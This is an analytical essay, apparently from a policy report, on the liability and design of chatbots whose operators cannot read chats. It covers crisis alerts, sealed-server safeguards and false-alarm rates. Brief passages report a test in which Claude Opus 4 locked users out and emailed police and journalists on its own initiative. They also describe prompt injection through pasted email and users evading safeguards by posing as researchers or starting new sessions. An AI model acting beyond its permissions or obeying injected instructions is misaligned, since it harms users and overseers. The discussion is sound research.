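The insurer runs a greater risk than Meta if it receives alerts about individual members. Suppose it receives an alert about a severe threat to another person, with the member's code. If the insurer thinks such alerts are usually right, it believes a particular danger is probable. A rule that staff never open the chat might then count as a deliberate step to avoid confirming that danger. The insurer would reply that it was keeping a promise it made to every member long before the alert. It could also try to confirm the danger another way, such as by phoning the member, which would make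 the accusation of blindness much harder to sustain.

### Whether an unread alert is knowledge

The law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, but a classifier is not an employee. If a classifier inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) scores a message as suicidal and then deletes the score, the company probably never knew of the risk. Similarly, the owner of an empty building does not know about a fire just because the smoke detector has gone off. The owner may still have been careless in installing a detector that nobody could hear, and the company may likewise have been careless in how it designed the system.

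An alert that reaches the insurer's inbox, however, may count as notice even if nobody opens it. In *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), a case about a pension plan, the Supreme Court held that people do not necessarily have "actual knowledge" of what is in documents they received but did not read. It left open whether a person who avoids reading them is wilfully blind. Commercial law is stricter with organisations. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, an organisation has notice once a message would have reached the responsible person if the organisation had used due diligence. That rule governs commercial dealings, not deaths, but a court could easily apply the same reasoning to an alert that sat unopened all night.

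OpenAI, the model provider, may know less than the insurer because Private Safety Processing gives it only an alert's category and severity. If the category were specific enough, OpenAI would know that someone using the insurer's chatbot might be about to kill another person, but it would not know either person's identity. That might support a duty to make sure the insurer had seen the alert, but it could not support a duty to warn a former partner whom OpenAI had no way to identify.

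Plaintiffs already use automated scores against companies. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports that, according to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. If a court treats those scores as OpenAI's knowledge, whether an employee saw the messages will matter less. The court could also avoid deciding what OpenAI knew by asking why its system did not do more with the scores.

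### Claims that do not depend on reading the chat

A person injured by a car with bad brakes does not have to prove that the manufacturer knew which driver would fail to stop. Product liability works this way in general. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, the Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Under California's second test, if the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

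A separate claim, negligent design, depends on whether the company took reasonable care to prevent harms it could foresee. A failure-to-warn claim concerns the product's dangers to users in general. A company needs to know about its product and its users to answer any of these claims, but it doesn't need to have seen the conversation that ended badly.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI, the National Law Review reports. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate safety testing and that the chatbot's tendency to agree with users reinforced delusions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October. The states say that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. A company could face that accusation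 even if no human could see its chatbot's conversations.

Courts may not accept every version of these claims. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The jury did not consider the product liability claims, because the court had decided that social media platforms are not products. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations have drafted a model bill that would treat chatbots as products.

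Claimants usually prove a defect by identifying the faulty part and describing a safer alternative. This is also hard to do with language models because, as the National Law Review notes, nobody can usually trace a given answer to a particular piece of programming. It is easier with the safeguards around the model. A claimant could point to a classifier set to flag only the most explicit messages, or a chatbot that never mentions a helpline.

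Design claims can also cover danger to others. A suit filed in November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. California has long allowed bystanders to sue the makers of defective products, so the former partner would not need to have been a customer.

But these claims are strongest when the model did something wrong. Suppose the insurer's chatbot refused to help, urged the member to call a crisis line and ended the conversation, and the member killed the former partner anyway. Since the chatbot's answers were fine, the family's complaint would be that nobody warned the victim, which depends on someone having known about the threat. The family could argue that the sealed design was the defect, but no court has yet held that encryption alone makes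 a product defective.

### Proving a case when nothing was stored

Most of the public detail in these cases comes from saved chats. Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, recounts the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems who fell while hurrying to meet a "young woman" in New York who was in fact a Meta chatbot. The transcripts showed that the chatbot had repeatedly assured him it was real and had given him an address. If the chat had disappeared when he closed the app, his family might never have learned why he left home.

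Someone suing a chatbot company that cannot read its users' conversations could look for screenshots, messages to friends about what the chatbot had said, and anything left on the user's phone. They could also demand the company's design documents, test results and user complaints, and have an expert send similar messages to the same version of the model.

This evidence could show that the chatbot tended to give dangerous answers, but it would be less useful for proving that the chatbot gave one to this person on this night. That limitation matters even under California's second test, because the maker has to justify its design only after the claimant shows that the design caused the injury. Courts can punish a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit, but they generally do not punish it for never creating them.

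In theory, liability moves to the design stage, as Christakis and Swire predict, but some of the evidence remains in the chat. Sealing the chat protects the company by limiting both what it knew and what anyone can prove.

### Why monitoring can be legally risky

A company that watches for danger creates a record of the dangers it missed. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a user named Alice who told ChatGPT for months about wanting to die, and then killed herself. It alleges that OpenAI's systems "tracked every word, stored them, and profiled Alice" but that the company never alerted a crisis provider. Nobody could make the same allegation about Incognito Chat.

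This problem arose with early online services. In 1991 a New York court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory publication it had not reviewed. In 1995 another New York court held its competitor Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. Together, the decisions gave online services a legal reason not to screen. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly to remove the penalty for screening.

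Companies also have an incentive to monitor, because they can use records of careful monitoring in their own defence. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, advises chatbot companies to assess, strengthen and document their safeguards before a lawsuit or regulator forces them to. But companies can document how a system works without keeping what users write, so a cautious company might follow this advice and still seal its chats.

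### Changing the incentive

One remedy is to protect companies that monitor in good faith. Section 230 protects services that remove objectionable posts in good faith. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies do not lose their legal protection just because they voluntarily look for illegal content. A similar rule for chatbots could prevent a plaintiff from using an alert as proof of a company's knowledge if the company had followed a published procedure for handling alerts.

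Such a rule should not protect a company that collects alerts and ignores them. It should also set conditions for protection, since otherwise a company that monitors nothing would be no worse off. Copyright law gives some reason to think companies would meet such conditions. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most internet providers to keep following the rules of the copyright safe harbour, even though the March ruling made them less likely to need it.

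Governments could also require testing before release. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends regulating design features rather than content, which suits a service whose content nobody can see. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* proposes outside evaluations in high-risk situations, with regular figures on missed crises, false alarms and how long it takes to connect a user with help. Testers can use invented conversations, and the results would give courts a standard for judging whether a design was careless.

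The tests would have to include long conversations and users who lie about why they are asking. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, reports that safeguards weaken as conversations go on, and describes a suicidal user who got past a chatbot's defences by claiming to be a student doing research. After testing, remote attestation could in principle let a user's phone check that the server was running the version that had passed.

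A third remedy is to give the user access to the record. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a sealed service that must log any user data before releasing it from its trusted execution environment. The log gives the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. The provider runs the log, but if it alters or deletes an entry, the user gets an error when retrieving the records. In a test with AI agents that often contacted outside services, logging added 0.44 per cent to task time.

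CORDE also stores past conversations in encrypted form, so incidents can be investigated later. In one demonstration, a malicious web page tricked an agent into leaking a user's secret. The user found the leak in the log and gave the provider a summary of the incident. A second agent, working inside the sealed system, read the saved messages and reported the cause without revealing the secret. A similar inquiry could help a bereaved family if the law gave them authority over the dead user's account.

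This openness could backfire when a user is a danger to others. If the insurer's chatbot sent a warning that the former partner was at risk, the log would show the member the warning and its recipient. The member might then act sooner or retaliate against the recipient. The designers would have to delay showing such entries, which would weaken the promise that users can see everything that leaves the system.

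### Does removing the last reader create a duty?

Some people think the insurer remains responsible because it knew that some members would write about suicide or violence, and it still chose an arrangement in which no person could respond. A hotel that dismisses its lifeguard cannot excuse a drowning by saying that nobody was there to see it, and it has to protect swimmers in some other way, such as with a fence or an alarm. On this view, the insurer does not have to read the chats, but it must find the closest substitute for what a human reader would have done. It also cannot claim to be a bystander, because its chatbot invites members to confide and then answers them.

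The argument depends on what the human readers did before they were removed. If the insurer had closed a telephone line staffed by nurses and replaced it with the chatbot, it would have removed people whose job was to respond to crises, and it would be fair to expect a serious replacement. Meta removed much less, because reviewers at an ordinary chatbot company see only a small share of chats, and the law may not require them to act on what they read. If the reviewers had no duty to intervene, the company cannot inherit one from them, although it may have duties for other reasons.

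Other people hold that offering confidentiality creates no duty at all. A shop that sells a diary with a lock isn't responsible for what the owner writes in it. Callers tell an anonymous helpline things they would tell nobody else because it cannot identify them. If the insurer's members thought a nurse might be reading, some would write nothing, so removing the reader would not have reduced their chance of rescue. Discussing the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Geist (2026) warns that making companies liable for failing to report private chats encourages them to watch everyone more closely.

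Neither comparison fits a chatbot very well. A diary does not reply, so it cannot talk its owner into anything. A helpline has a human listener who can stay on the line until morning. Helplines also differ on confidentiality. Counsellors on the American 988 line sometimes send emergency services without the caller's consent, while Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line for transgender people, promises not to.

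The case for confidentiality is much stronger for suicide than for murder. A suicidal user benefits from the privacy and bears most of the risk, but the intended victim of a murder never agreed to the risk and gets no benefit. In many places, therapists are already allowed or required to break confidentiality when a patient threatens someone else, and it is hard to see why a chatbot's confidentiality should be stricter.

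Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting in the deep fryer case, doubted that people who avoid knowledge are always as guilty as people who have it. He gave the example of a defence lawyer who avoids finding out whether a client is lying on the witness stand, and suggested that the lawyer's guilt may depend on the reasons for staying ignorant. Suppose two insurers knew equally little about the member at 2 a.m., but one had tested its chatbot on hundreds of invented crises and asked each member to name an emergency contact, while the other had only sealed the chats. The first would have a much better claim that it was protecting its members' privacy and not itself.

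## What could a model do by itself when nobody reviews the chat?

An insurer that has promised never to read its members' chats can still decide in advance what its software will do when a member is in danger. The table lists six measures, roughly in order of how much information leaves the chat. Those that alert someone outside the conversation usually require the system to identify the member, which a private service is designed to avoid. The last column is a forecast based on general negligence and product law, since courts have not ruled on most of these arrangements.

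| Measure | What the system must know | What leaves the chat | Who can stop it | Who would probably answer for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply with a crisis number | Country | Nothing | The member can ignore it | Deployer, and perhaps the model provider |
| Refusal or temporary block | Nothing, unless the block has to outlast the session | Nothing | Whoever sets the rule | Deployer, and perhaps the model provider |
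| Connection to a crisis line | Rough location, sometimes age | What the member tells the counsellor, and perhaps a phone number | The member, by declining or hanging up | Deployer for a wrong number, crisis line for its advice |
| Notice to a contact chosen in advance | The member's name and the contact's details | The fact that suicide came up | The member, by removing the contact beforehand | Deployer |
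| Safety signal to the deployer | A code that the deployer can match to a name | The kind and severity of the danger | Nobody, unless the design includes a delay | Deployer for its response, and perhaps the classifier's maker |
| Automatic report to emergency services | Name and exact location | Name, location and kind of danger | The member, if there is a countdown | Deployer |

### Replies, refusals and blocks

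A model can give a user a crisis number without reducing the user's privacy. The software needs only the user's country, since 988 connects to counsellors in the United States and Canada but not in France. Even a service whose operator can't read the chats could determine the country. WhatsApp users can generate reports about their own Private Processing requests, and Meta says these include the country code of the user's phone number, the language setting and the time zone.

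*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. It says Claude should point users to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the deployer instructs it not to.

A chatbot can do more than display a crisis line number. *AI and Suicide Prevention* describes a method called QPR, for "question, persuade, refer", which people without clinical training can learn. They ask directly whether someone is thinking of suicide and has a plan, persuade the person to accept help, and refer them to it. One person consulted for the primer wondered whether chatbots could do the same. A chatbot is available at 2 a.m., and the method doesn't require a diagnosis. But the best predictor of suicide is a previous attempt or self-harm, and most AI systems have no access to that history. A health insurer might have a record of it if it paid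 for a hospital stay, but members might not want their claims records fed into a chatbot.

Refusal makes most sense for the member who wants help killing a former partner, but it is riskier for someone who is suicidal. According to Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, Incognito Chat responds to harmful topics by steering the user towards helpful information if it can, then refusing to answer, and may "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely" (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*).

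*AI and Suicide Prevention* warns that cutting off a person in crisis may itself harm them. Elliot Taylor, whose company ThroughLine connects chatbot users with helplines, raises the same concern in Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). He points out that when a chatbot shuts down such a conversation, nobody knows it happened and the person may still have no support. If the service keeps no record, nobody could find out later either.

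### The checks inside Meta's sealed servers

Incognito Chat's safeguards run inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), alongside the model. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* explains how they fit together.

1. The model itself declines some requests, such as how to build a bomb, because Meta trained it to. Companies generally train such models to direct suicidal users to support instead of refusing to talk.
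2. Separate classifiers score the conversation. If a score crosses a threshold that Meta has set in advance, the system refuses even if the model would have answered.
3. If a user repeatedly tries to get around the safeguards, the system stops answering for a while.
4. The TEE encrypts whatever reply results, so Meta's ordinary servers cannot tell a refusal from any other answer.

Meta also hides the size of the traffic between the classifiers and the software that coordinates them, because an observer might otherwise guess a classifier's output from it.

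It is less clear which classifiers are running. Christakis and Swire name three tools, but they took the names from a Meta post about Llama 3, an older model than the one Incognito Chat launched with. Only Llama Guard 2 checks conversations for harmful content in general. The other two deal with insecure code and AI assistance with cyberattacks.

These checks miss the same things as the checks on an ordinary chatbot: ambiguous requests, new tricks for evading the rules, real plans presented as fiction, and requests that become harmful only over many messages. Meta's engineers also cannot study the conversations that went wrong unless users report them. Because the TEE keeps nothing between sessions, a user could escape a temporary block by starting a new session, unless the phone had recorded the block.

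The checks also cannot alert anyone, and adding an alarm would create a new security problem. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Meta's white paper treats this risk as contained because features built on Private Processing share data with nobody else, so a model that follows the hidden instructions has nowhere to send a user's private details. With an alarm in place, if a user pasted in an email with hidden instructions, the model might raise a false alarm or put private details into a real one. An alarm limited to fixed codes for the kind and severity of danger could leak very little, but it could still be false.

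### Connecting the user to a crisis line

ThroughLine, which Taylor runs, keeps a list of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries and checks it constantly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired it. When one of their chatbots detects a possible crisis, it sends the user to ThroughLine, which finds an available service nearby that is staffed by people. The referrals cover self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders.

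A sealed service could use such a list without revealing which users needed it. A list of 1,600 helplines is small enough for the phone to download in full and search privately, whereas asking ThroughLine's servers for a suicide line in a particular town would reveal something about the user. The phone would need to update its copy often, because calling a number that nobody answers could make a crisis worse.

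The user still has to accept the connection. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, some people avoid helplines because they fear that a call will bring the police or lead to involuntary psychiatric hospitalization. Before connecting the user, a chatbot could explain what a particular line does in an emergency, and it could offer one that does not send help without consent.

A model can offer less to the member who intends to kill a former partner. Britain has a helpline for people worried about their own abusive behaviour, the Respect Phoneline, but it is closed overnight. ThroughLine's domestic violence referrals are for people at risk of being abused, so they would suit the former partner better than the member.

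ThroughLine is testing a tool for users who show signs of violent extremism. It would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental-health services. The Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that began after the 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand, is in talks about providing guidance. Taylor has not decided whether the tool might alert the authorities about dangerous users, and says the risk of provoking them would be a factor. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, called the idea good and necessary, but said its success may depend on follow-up and on the services users reach.

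### Alerting someone the user chose

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the best-known system of this kind, which the company began to roll out on 7 May 2026. An adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept the role. If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious suicide risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact themselves. A small team of trained people then reviews the chat. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app, saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in with the user. The message includes no quotes from the chat.

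Staff review every case before the trusted contacts feature sends a notice, and OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour. The feature therefore cannot work in its present form where nobody may read the chat. The insurer could not turn it on in any case, because it is available only for personal ChatGPT accounts, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. The help page also warns users that the feature is not an emergency service.

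The user keeps some control. ChatGPT must tell the user that it may notify the contact before a reviewer sees the conversation or a notice goes out. Users can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. But OpenAI doesn't describe a button for stopping a notice once a review has begun.

Even without human review, an automatic notice to a user's chosen contact would have a good deal in its favour. The user agreed to it, it discloses little, and the contact knows the user well enough to judge whether something is wrong. A mistaken notice might lead to an embarrassing phone call from a sister or damage the user's trust in her. It could do more harm if the contact is controlling or violent and pressured the user to choose them.

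Teenagers have less say over alerts. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who link their account to their child's. A trained team reviews signs of acute distress before the company contacts the parent. Here too, a service whose staff cannot read chats would have to drop the human check. The child may also have good reason to fear the parent's reaction. Adam's Law makes an exception for such children, but a program would have to judge the risk from the chat alone.

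Trusted Contact deals only with suicide. A member planning to kill a former partner is unlikely to nominate someone who would reveal the plan.

### Alerting the deployer or the police

Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's monitoring system for business customers, already sends safety signals about misuse. An insurer could receive an alert about a suicidal member the same way, with a code that it could match to the member's name.

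A report to emergency services needs a location as well as a name. In the United States, a 911 call goes to a centre near the caller, so a server in Virginia could not simply dial 911 to get an ambulance to a member in Ohio. The member's own phone could make that call and supply its location. The phone also already holds the member's words and identity, so if it raised the alarm, the sealed server would not need to learn who the member was.

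Automatic reports to the police would also invite abuse. People already make false emergency calls to send armed officers to somebody else's home. If a chatbot called the police based on a classifier's score, anyone with access to a victim's account could send officers to the victim's home by typing a convincing threat.

OpenAI's published procedure for threats to other people still relies on human judgment. When a conversation might involve serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further using structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

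### What providers allow a model to do on its own

A model can contact someone outside the chat only if it is connected to a phone or email system, as an AI agent that manages a user's inbox is. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police when testers gave it such tools, told it to take initiative and showed it serious wrongdoing.

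Anthropic currently wants Claude to rule out, almost entirely, reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission. Askell and colleagues accept that such reporting could in principle be right once the model has exhausted other options. But they think Claude's judgment isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly told models not to make themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

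These rules are about a model acting without permission, so they do not stop the insurer from building an alarm, telling its members about it and deciding when it goes off. The insurer would then be responsible for that decision, and the model would be carrying out a procedure its deployer had approved. Members could also predict this more easily than a model that decides case by case whether to call somebody.

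### Cars, watches and Samaritans Radar

Machines already call for help without a person's approval. Since the end of March 2018, the EU has required new car models to include eCall. When sensors detect a serious crash, the car dials the emergency number 112 and sends its location, direction of travel and a few other details. It also opens a voice line so an operator can ask what happened.

Apple's watches have been able to detect hard falls since 2018. The watch sounds an alarm and taps the wearer's wrist. If the wearer doesn't move for about a minute, it starts a countdown, then calls emergency services, plays a recorded message with the location, and texts the wearer's emergency contacts. A wearer who is fine can cancel the call.

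On 29 October 2014, Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched a free app called Samaritans Radar. The app searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to", and emailed the subscriber when it found one. The charity suspended the app nine days later, after many Twitter users, including people with mental-health problems, objected. It closed the app permanently in March 2015.

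The tweets were public, but the people who wrote them had not agreed to be monitored, and the app did not tell them when it sent an alert. Anyone could subscribe, including a stalker or a bully, who would then learn when the person was at their weakest. At first, individuals could not opt out. The app also looked for phrases that people use every day as jokes or complaints.

A chatbot alarm could avoid most of these mistakes by asking for consent, letting the member choose the recipient and showing the member every alert. But like Radar, it would have to interpret words, which is harder than measuring a car's violent deceleration. Silence is also harder to interpret. A watch can detect that its wearer is lying still after a fall, but a member who stops typing may be dying, asleep or on the phone to a friend.

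### A design for the insurer

The insurer could combine these elements in a system that works without anyone reading a chat. The times below are only illustrative.

When members sign up, the app asks them to consent in advance to what it should do if they seem close to suicide. They can have it notify a relative or alert a nurse at the insurer, they can allow the nurse to send an ambulance, or they can decline all of these. A relative has to accept the role, as in Trusted Contact. The app explains that the alarm can fail and does not replace a call to 988 or 911, because the insurer may be liable if it runs the alarm carelessly and members rely on it.

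A classifier scores each message and returns the score to the member's phone. If a message gives both a plan and a time, like the one the member writes at 2 a.m., it crosses the threshold and the alarm process starts at once. If a message is vaguer, the model asks directly whether the member intends to die and has the means to do it, and the classifier scores the answer. The insurer should publish the rule in general terms.

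The phone gives the member time to cancel the alarm. It shows a message such as "We will contact your sister and our nurse at 2:06. Tap here to stop this," and offers to connect the member to a crisis line. *AI and Suicide Prevention* points out that people can move towards crisis and back towards stability within one conversation, so the phone should check the latest score before it sends the alarm.

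Someone determined to die will tap the button, so the insurer could let members decide at sign-up, while they are well, whether it should appear. Some psychiatric patients already write advance directives setting out how they want to be treated in a crisis. A member who gives up the button accepts that false alarms will go out too.

The window also creates an engineering problem, because a phone may suspend an app that its user has closed. The phone could send the signal to the insurer's server at 2:01 and instruct it to release the signal at 2:06 unless the phone withdraws it. But the server would then receive every alarm, even those the member cancels.

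At 2:06 the nurse receives the member's code, the category "danger to self", the severity and the time, but no text from the chat. Only the insurer can match the code to a name, address and phone number. The sister gets a fixed sentence asking her to check in. The nurse phones the member. If nobody answers, the nurse sends an ambulance, provided the member has agreed to it. The app could send an encrypted message of the same size at regular intervals, usually meaning "no alarm", so that outsiders can't tell when an alarm goes out.

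**Outside audit.** The insurer could promise the same safeguards that Meta uses for its WhatsApp scam alert. Meta publishes the classifier's weights so that researchers can check that it looks only for scams, and it records each version in a public log before any phone receives it. The phone chooses at random which test version it will use, so Meta cannot send a special version to one person. Users can see which messages the classifier scanned and what it concluded. These safeguards would partly address the fear that somebody might quietly extend the alarm to other subjects. However, people could study the published classifier to learn how to avoid setting it off, or how to set it off on purpose.

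The auditors should also test the alarm with invented conversations and check that the nurse's line works at night. If the insurer uses a TEE, the auditors should check that the software fingerprint that phones verify covers the threshold and the list of categories. A gap like the one Trail of Bits found in Meta's fingerprint would let an insider lower the threshold or add a category without phones detecting the change.

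This design gives the suicidal member a reasonable chance of help within about ten minutes, if the classifier is right and the nurse is at work. It does much less for the former partner, because the member who intends to kill would refuse the alarm at sign-up or cancel it. For danger to others, the insurer would have to make the alarm a condition of using the chatbot and leave out the cancel button. It should probably also leave out the on-screen warning, which might prompt the member to act sooner.

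Even then, the nurse would receive only a code and the category "danger to another person". Without the former partner's name, the nurse could not warn them. The nurse could ask the police to visit the member, but could tell the police almost nothing about the threat. To make a warning possible, the insurer would have to add that name to the signal, and perhaps the sentence containing the threat. It would also have to tell members before they start that a serious threat to kill someone will not stay private.

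## How often would automatic escalation be wrong, and at what cost?

If nobody checks its alarms, even a very accurate classifier that looks for danger in chats will mostly raise them about people who are safe, because real emergencies are a tiny share of all conversations. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. It is small if the insurer's nurse phones, but can be great if armed police visit.

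### Why most alarms would be false

*Sensitivity* is the share of real emergencies that a classifier flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged conversations that are real emergencies, and it depends on how rare emergencies are as well as on the classifier.

In an invented example, the insurer's members have 1,000,000 conversations in a year, 500 of which involve real and imminent danger. The classifier flags 90 per cent of those 500.

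| | 1% of harmless chats wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 450 | 450 |
| Emergencies missed | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | 9,995 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | About 4% | About 31% |
| Alarms per night | About 29 | About 4 |

The general formula, in which prevalence means the share of conversations that involve real danger, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

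At the higher error rate, the nurse would phone about 29 members a night, and on average one of them would be in danger. Nine alarms in ten would be correct only if the classifier wrongly flagged at most about one harmless conversation in 20,000.

A customer therefore learns very little from a company's claim that its classifier is "accurate". According to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI has claimed up to 99.8 per cent accuracy in detecting self-harm content. In the invented example, a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.95 per cent of conversations correctly but miss all 500 emergencies.

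The insurer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more real cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### How often people write about suicide or violence

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer calculated that this came to about 1.2 million people a week, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. OpenAI also found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05 per cent of messages. It warned that these estimates could change materially, because small differences in method have large effects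 on measurements of such rare events.

The invented example uses the same rate as OpenAI's figure, 500 in a million, but for imminent danger. OpenAI's figure is much broader because it also covers people who think about suicide without planning it. If imminent danger is rarer than the example assumes, a larger share of alarms will be false.

Rates are higher where people go specifically to talk about their mental health. In a random sample of 600 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for that purpose, clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in six, or 1 per cent. The rate for an insurer's general support chatbot would probably fall between those for Ash and ChatGPT.

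Much less information is available about threats to others. OpenAI disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027. Nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate without knowing how many users wrote about violence, how many meant it and how many the reviewers dismissed.

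Talk of violence is also harder to sort than talk of suicide. OpenAI notes that people bring up violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts. OpenAI's referrals work out at roughly 15 a week. If software sent reports automatically and wrongly reported one in a million of 800 million users each week, it would send about 800 false reports a week, some fifty times OpenAI's current total.

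### What the audit of 20,000 conversations found

The largest published test on real users is *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Ash. The audit was first released in January 2026 and later expanded. It drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. Ash has two layers of protection: the chatbot itself, which can respond with a crisis number, and a separate safety classifier. The audit added a language model judge, which read each conversation four times.

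In the September batch, the judge flagged 576 conversations at least once. The safety classifier had already caught 300 of them, so clinicians read the other 276 and confirmed suicidal or self-harm content in 45. In December, the researchers counted only the 224 conversations that the judge had flagged at least three times out of four. The classifier had caught 156 of these, and clinicians confirmed suicidal or self-harm content in 35 of the other 68.

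The classifier had therefore missed 80 confirmed cases. In 77 of these, the chatbot had given the user crisis resources anyway. The other three all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One user had written only the letters "SH" at the end of a session. Another had promised the chatbot to contact a person, and a third had calmed down during the chat, but neither received a helpline number.

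The count of three failures in 20,000 conversations may be too low, because clinicians did not read most of the conversations and could find a failure only where the judge had flagged something. To check for others, clinicians who did not know the software's verdicts read the random sample of 600. They found risk in six conversations. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each.

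Six cases are too few to establish the judge's sensitivity. Catching all six is statistically compatible with a judge that catches only 54 per cent of such conversations. The sample gives a better estimate of false alarms because it includes 594 harmless conversations. The judge wrongly flagged five of those, so six of its eleven flags, or about 55 per cent, were correct.

That share would fall sharply on a general chatbot. If the judge made errors at the same rate in the insurer's million conversations and caught all 500 emergencies, it would also raise about 8,400 false alarms, so only about 6 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

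The audit also shows that a system can reply well and still fail to raise an alarm. If Ash's maker had connected an alarm to the safety classifier, it would not have gone off in those 80 conversations, even though most of the users saw a crisis number. The classifier caught 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Even if all 456 involved real risk, the classifier caught at most 85 per cent of the real cases in that group.

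Stamatis and colleagues recorded whether the chatbot offered crisis resources, but not whether anyone used them or came to harm. Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The audit did not cover threats to other people, so its findings don't apply to the case of the former partner.

### Indirect statements

People in danger often do not say so plainly. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours, where black meant thinking intensely about self-harm or suicide and red meant being about to act. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier was not triggered, but the chatbot still had the meanings in its memory and offered help. If the service had deleted the conversation after each session, the chatbot would have had no record of what the code meant the next night.

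Hanson describes pilot tests in which language models reliably recognised explicit statements but handled passive ones inconsistently. In one test, the user wrote of wondering about death lately, without any thought of how or when. The chatbot treated the message as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. The insurer's member is an easier case because they state both an intention and a plan.

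Pediatrician Ryan Brewster and his colleagues posed as teenagers in 75 conversations with 25 popular chatbots, covering self-harm, sexual assault and drug use. General-purpose models failed to refer the user to suitable help in about a quarter of their conversations, and companion chatbots did worse, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*.

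Long conversations cause a different kind of error, because an earlier remark can change the meaning of a harmless-looking question. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one chat into later ones for a limited time. In internal tests spanning several conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. These tests measured whether the model replied safely in conversations designed to be dangerous, not how often harmless ones would set off an alarm. A sealed service could use the method only if the user's phone stored the notes.

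### Detecting words and predicting actions

A classifier can correctly identify suicidal content without correctly predicting what the person will do. The Ash clinicians judged whether a conversation contained such content, which is much easier than judging whether the person who wrote it would attempt suicide that night.

Clinicians are poor at predicting who will die by suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* cites an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre in the United States, that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Statistical models have not solved this problem. In 2019 Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 models for predicting suicide attempts and deaths. Many looked accurate overall, but for most of the models that predicted deaths, no more than 1 per cent of the people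 flagged went on to die by suicide.

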